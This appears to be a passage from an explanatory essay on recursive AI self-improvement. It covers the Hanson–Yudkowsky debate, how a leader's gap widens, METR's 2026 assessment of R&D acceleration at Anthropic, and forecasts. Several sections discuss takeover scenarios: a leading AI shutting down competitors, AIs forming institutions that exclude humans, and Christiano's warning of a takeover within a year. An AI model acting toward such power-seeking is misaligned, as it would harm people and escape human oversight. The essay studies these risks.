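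A local explosion would need a great many powerful insights about architecture in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together multiply it by about a million. He thought even this was not nearly enough for an unnoticed project to overtake the rest of the world, and he had seen no sign of such insights in AI research.

### What past growth suggests

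Hanson's other main evidence was economic history. He counts only three times in the past few million years when growth suddenly sped up and stayed fast: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he argues that the gains spread more equally each time and that all three jumps came mainly from better ways to share innovations. Dozens of other factors came and went over the same period without causing a jump. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor, but he thinks its newness is little reason to expect another jump.

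Hanson did expect another jump in growth eventually. In 2008 he estimated from earlier jumps that the world economy might come to double every week to every month, after a transition of a few years at most. Yudkowsky expected even faster change, but Hanson thought their main disagreement was about whether the growth would be local.

Three jumps are a small sample, and the two with the most equal gains both happened among people with much the same brains. Yudkowsky objected that a trend need not continue when its underlying cause changes, as it would if machines took over the thinking. Gains can also be shared more equally than before and still be very unequal, as they were when industrial countries ruled much of the world for generations.

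The growth Hanson himself forecasts would make it harder for followers to keep up. If an innovation takes four years to reach a follower, the follower is a quarter of a doubling behind in an economy that doubles every 16 years, but 48 doublings behind in one that doubles every month. Innovations would have to spread almost 200 times as fast to keep followers as close as before. AI might speed up copying that much, but we can't tell from economic history whether it would.

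### Local and distributed explosions

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked again why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling ahead, if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind humans.

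He then described two extreme kinds of explosion:

| | Extremely local | Extremely distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share what they learn | Similar enough to trade skills and code |
| Projects | Few, and mostly secretive | Many, which publish or sell their advances |
| Where a system's improvements come from | Its own changes to itself | Mostly the rest of the industry |
| Adding hardware | One system grows and keeps coherent goals | Large systems split into parts with their own goals |
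| A small lead | Seven days can become a technological gulf | Followers catch up cheaply |
| Result | One system can restrict all the others | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

The rows don't have to go together. A few secretive companies could use very similar designs, for example.

Very large returns on self-improvement would make an explosion local, meaning confined to one system, almost regardless of other factors. Yudkowsky gives the deliberately absurd example of a trick that provides superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds after someone finds it. Nobody else is likely to find the trick in that time, and the finder has no reason to sell it. Yudkowsky leaned toward a local explosion mainly because he expected large returns. But he accepted that sharing had sped up progress in open-source chess programs, and said that this and Hanson's argument about converging designs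 had changed his view significantly. He thought local and shared growth might even be closely enough balanced for policy to decide between them.

An intelligence explosion spread across many AIs could still leave people behind. Nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain, so Yudkowsky compared humans to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Hanson had argued in 2008 that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. This gives AIs a reason to spare humans, but it assumes that they couldn't set up institutions that protect only AIs.

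### Companies with many copies of one model

In 2026, the improving system is usually a company, with its staff, its chips and many copies of its latest model. The leading companies have thousands of employees and use some of the largest data centers in the world, whereas Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be describing a small project in a basement.

Hanson was largely right about design. Most leading language models are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017 and competitors then adopted. Content has also mattered a great deal. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better training data raised efficiency more than better designs did.

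Yudkowsky was right that AI systems can't easily exchange what they have learned. An engineer can't simply copy a skill from one company's model into another's, even when both are transformers. But a company that upgrades its own model can replace every copy at once, so improvements spread much faster within a company than between companies.

Rivals have ways around this barrier. They can ask a released model many questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. They can also hire people who worked on the model, read published research, or learn that something is possible and look for their own way to do it. Hanson listed such leaks in 2008 among the factors that keep competitors close together. He also listed interdependence. When competitors need parts or services from one another, some of the winner's gains go to the others. For example, an AI company that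 rents data centers to a rival earns more as the rival grows.

### How faster progress widens a lead

Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would favor the leader. If a rival stays a few months behind while progress speeds up, those months cover more progress, so the gap in capability widens. He thinks this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated for AI software. A is then about 1.4 times as efficient as B. Now suppose AI makes A's progress four times as fast. Three months later, B reaches the level at which A sped up. If B then speeds up by the same amount, it stays exactly three months behind, but those three months now contain a year of progress at the old pace. A is four times as efficient as B. If B never speeds up, the gap keeps growing:

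| Months since A sped up | A's lead if B also speeds up | A's lead if B never speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months of progress at the old pace (1.4 times as efficient) | 3 months (1.4 times) |
| 3 | 12 months (4 times) | 12 months (4 times) |
| 6 | 12 months (4 times) | 21 months (11 times) |
| 12 | 12 months (4 times) | 39 months (about 90 times) |

B could also get faster at copying. If AI helped it cut its lag from three months to about three weeks, A would again be only 1.4 times as efficient as B.

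A single fourfold speed-up widens the gap only once, provided B eventually speeds up too. If progress keeps accelerating, the same lag produces an ever larger gap. For example, if dA/dt = kA^r with k = 1 and r = 1.5, a rival that is always 0.25 units of time behind has an A of 2.6 when the leader's is 4, but only 33 when the leader's is 400. If r is below 1, the ratio between them shrinks instead.

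A wide gap may still be temporary. If A's progress levels off, B can reach the same level three months later, unless A has used the time to stop B. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter ones. He was arguing for limits on China's access to AI chips, which would also hold back some of his company's competitors.

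Faster research alone doesn't explain why a lead would last. The leader would have to turn its lead into something rivals can't copy, such as control of the chip supply. It could use its better AI to earn more money and buy chips that a rival would otherwise have bought. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, the leading AI can also shut down its competitors.

### Measuring a rival's lag

One way to estimate a rival's lag is to compare the models each company has released. If company B's new model does as well on a set of tests as company A's did three months earlier, B seems to be three months behind.

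A lag that stayed short for years would be good evidence that advances soon spread beyond one company. But the lag could differ between skills, and AI research is the skill that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Developers can also train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at other work.

A bigger problem is that such comparisons cover only public models, and a company may keep its strongest model internal. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for five months before releasing it, while the follower waits only one month. If the follower's public models are three months behind, its actual lag is seven months (3 + 5 − 1). If efficiency doubles every six months, the leader is 2.2 times as efficient as the follower, rather than the 1.4 times implied by the public gap. If both companies wait equally long, the public gap is accurate.

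Keeping models internal could also lengthen rivals' lag behind the leader, because rivals can't distill a model they can't use and may not even know what it can do. If a company did this while its research was speeding up, it could build a large lead that comparisons of public models would not reveal.

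## What measurements inside AI companies show

Anthropic let METR study its internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. The researchers interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the researchers did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

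The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

That interval accounts only for statistical noise. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the data, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the change, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 the less reliable estimate.

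Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits when internal models are included.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks of the kind found in benchmarks, and its link to broader ability is uncertain. Anthropic's models are also nearing the top score on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. The result also depends on the choice of scale, as it does with chess ratings.

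METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration, in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, but this estimate allows for the growth of research compute, which includes compute for experiments, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

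People still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, but the removals leave the public to rely on METR's judgment, especially for the 80 percent figure.

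There are some reasons to trust that judgment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

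In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

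Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

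### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more. She works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. **Algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast.** Models get better through both better algorithms and more training compute. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. If algorithms used to account for two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If they accounted for half, they must improve 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
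2. **Labor has to speed up by the square of that.** Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI speeds up only the labor. Four times the labor then makes research twice as fast, and nine times the labor makes it three times as fast. Researchers must therefore be 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. **Harder problems raise the number again.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's staff is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the extra labor. After several months at the faster pace, she estimates that researchers must be about 10 times as fast.

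This is as if everyone at the company did everything ten times faster, including reading and talking. Cotra stresses that having ten times as many researchers would be different, because they would get in one another's way.

The second step depends most on how well labor can replace experiments, which nobody has tested. Cotra's version corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 with equal weights. If the elasticity were 2, researchers would need to be only 4.7 times as fast for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If it were 0.5, research effort could never more than double, no matter how much labor was added, so something other than labor would have to explain part of the acceleration.

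Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but notes that it is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as fast. The match is some support for her estimate, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

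However, the third step of her calculation also counts against that extrapolation. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, AI has to keep getting more useful just to keep progress at the doubled pace.

Suppose a company's staff grows 2.4-fold a year and its chips 3.3-fold, roughly the industry rates. The product of the two then grows about 8-fold a year, which in Cotra's model was just enough to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. To keep them improving twice as fast, the product has to grow about 64-fold (8 × 8) a year. Staff and chips still supply only a factor of 8, so the speedup from AI has to grow 8-fold a year too. If AI had to make researchers 4 times as fast at the start, it would have to make them about 11 times as fast after six months and 32 times as fast after a year.

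The speedups reported by staff have grown at nearly this rate. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reportedly worked about 4 times as fast with Claude Mythos, and by November the reported speedup was 12 times. That is a threefold rise in seven months, or between six- and sevenfold a year. Taken at face value, this growth is about enough to sustain a doubled pace of progress, but not to keep increasing the pace. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they show only that large gains for researchers are compatible with steady progress.

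Compounding is still possible, because models could become useful faster than ideas become hard to find, and AI could eventually do whole research projects without people. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is.

### A doubled pace and a self-sustaining one

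In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a stricter test, under which an acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

In their model, whether this happens depends on three numbers:

- the returns to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency rises for a given rise in research effort;
- how much more capable models become when algorithmic efficiency rises;
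- how much more research gets done when models become more capable.

The product of these three numbers has to be more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues used existing data for the first two. For the third, they calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

For example, suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last and adds five points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 percent, five points double it, and the next doubling of efficiency takes the same time as the last. If each point raises productivity by 9 percent, five points raise it by 54 percent, and the next doubling of efficiency takes 30 percent longer.

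Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity had grown by roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents came out. At that rate, research becomes four times as productive over 16 points, compared with more than nine times at 15 percent per point. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger, and might become self-sustaining in the near future.

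Whether METR's assessment, published seven weeks later, changes this verdict depends partly on what counts as research productivity. If researchers became 10 times as fast while the index rose 16 points, their speed grew 15.5 percent per point, just above the threshold. But in Cotra's model, 10 times the labor raises total research effort only about 3.2-fold, because experiments matter as much as labor. By that measure, productivity grew 7.5 percent per point, well below the threshold. Both figures are too high if the index has risen more than 16 points since coding agents came out.

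The current gain per point could also be above 15 percent even if the average is below it, because the first coding agents may have helped little and the latest ones a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from METR's results in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that each point has recently brought a larger gain than the one before.

The November findings therefore make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely than it looked in September, but they don't establish that one has begun. Anthropic was hiring and adding chips throughout the period METR studied, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had stopped doing so. METR's main figure compares the average pace in two periods, so the pace could have doubled once and then stayed level rather than continuing to rise.

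An acceleration that meets the condition could still be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI might quickly improve one part of training but leave another unchanged, and the unchanged part would eventually limit the whole. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where it can measure the results, but improve more slowly at most other work. METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether an acceleration is narrow or broad.

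### Naam's skeptical case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and science fiction author, thinks the loop is much weaker than this. In late September 2026, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7 (15 divided by 9). The difference between these estimates shows how little the available data constrain the answer.

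Naam accepts that AI is improving very fast and that it helps with its own development. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

He also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's results are good evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic. A skeptic who relies on the lower estimates, 1.1 and 1.4, would have to explain why they are better than the rest.

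His argument about maintaining the pace is stronger. In the example with staff and chips, AI had to make researchers 8 times faster every year, and progress still did not accelerate further. Better measurements of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find would test this directly, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

Naam accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he too wants better data. His argument is about whether the loop sustains itself, so even if he is right, AI could still progress extremely fast by the standards of other technologies.

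### Code and delegated work

Companies publish other figures that are easier to obtain than METR's but harder to interpret. In an October 2026 securities filing, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

This doesn't mean that research was ten times as fast, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. When code becomes easier to produce, people also write more of it, including code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Code that passes tests may still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in one popular benchmark.

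The amount of code can still be informative. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated the effect on a researcher's total output and found more than a twofold speed-up from coding agents alone in every standard economic model he tried, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The number of lines does not measure the code's quality, however, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his result.

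Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that this estimate rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to more than 26 percent in August. This measure is closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion than the share of code Claude writes.

But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI does not automatically speed up the whole process. The same chart has a higher level of automation, which appears to mean that AI does a task entirely by itself, and Anthropic puts 0% of work at that level. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

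He compares this with what happened at software companies. A year earlier, many people had expected an explosion of new software once AI could write almost all of the code. AI now does this for many teams. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained, and companies still need engineers.

This is a useful warning about task counts, but in AI research, unlike most software work, a company can often measure directly whether a new training method works better, without waiting for customers to notice. METR's benchmark data also measure the models this research produces, so they avoid much of Narayanan's objection, though only for well-specified tasks.

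According to Patel, daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers also rose, from about $1,000 at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The researchers presumably found the agents useful, but these figures don't measure how much they discovered with them.

Company revenue can be misleading for a different reason. Growth in the combined revenue of several companies can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it.

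### What staff think

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. METR's best-known evidence on this is a randomized trial from 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

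That trial used models from early 2025, so it shows little about how much AI helps today. METR (2026) described newer data on how AI speeds up software developers in its February progress report. The older result is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers misjudged both the direction and the size of the effect.

Company surveys have other problems. A May review by METR (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its AI was unlikely to automate research dangerously. The sample was too small, the answers were not detailed enough, and the wording might have influenced respondents. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

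Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure from April is very unlikely to be literally true. If it were, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. A person who writes code four times as fast might honestly report a fourfold gain, even if coding takes up only part of the day. If it takes up half, the overall gain is 1.6-fold.

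The later twelvefold figure could be inflated in the same way. Cotra's calculation somewhat supports it, because it starts from benchmark scores instead of opinions. But if METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, so is Cotra's figure.

### Discoveries outside the companies

In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models had increased the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

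This approach relies on finished results, such as new proofs and faster algorithms, so nobody has to guess how many hours AI saved. But public records can miss discoveries that AI companies keep secret, and a burst of discoveries in mathematics does not mean that AI research has sped up by the same amount.

The evidence from mathematics has become much stronger since August. Patel points to hundreds of new results and a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize) that AI solved in 88 hours. He thinks AI research will be next. Mathematicians care about new concepts and theories as well as answers, but an AI company mainly cares whether a method makes its models better. AI is already good at trying huge numbers of ideas and combining methods from different fields, and Patel argues that much of AI research progresses this way.

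He gives the example of the transformer, which came out in 2017. Its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was in use before then, and one AI researcher thinks people could have combined the parts two years earlier. An AI that tried many combinations might have found it sooner.

But checking a new training method may take a large experiment, while a computer can check a formal proof with little computation.

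### Forecasts

Most forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 put the automation of AI research several years away. The trend in 2025 implied that AI agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in less than a decade. METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, started from that trend and asked forecasters what would happen if AI sped up its own development. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032.

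Jack Clark of Anthropic expects a related milestone earlier. In mid-2026, he thought it 60 percent likely that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help before 2029, according to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true even if no company let AI do this. It doesn't cover how much better the successor would be or how quickly the next one would follow.

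METR's assessment surprised many forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that METR's results imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance by November.

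The group moved its predictions much earlier. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The whole group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

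| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kwa | When will AI do 99 percent of AI research and development? | About 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | Clark | Will AI be able to create its successor without people by the end of 2028? | 60 percent |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Will there be a superhuman AI researcher before 2029? | 50 percent |
| November 10, 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | When will there be a superhuman AI researcher? | Probably 2027 |
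| November 10, 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Will AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028? | 35 to 65 percent |
| November 13, 2026 | Patel | When will AI at least match the best human experts in every field? | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

The new forecast from Lifland and colleagues does not depend entirely on compounding. When they extended the recent rate of progress without further acceleration, they still predicted a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the growth in self-reported speed-ups gave a date of mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027.

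These results rely on some of the same assumptions and evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Most of them assume that some recent trend will continue. METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the group's new dates, and Patel also cites it as evidence. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.3 than to 2, several of the November forecasts are probably too early for the same reason.

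In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, written in October, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be better than any human engineer at running large numbers of chips. That would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models themselves dramatically different in kind.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, is much more worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Christiano described a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, and their 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that neither happens.
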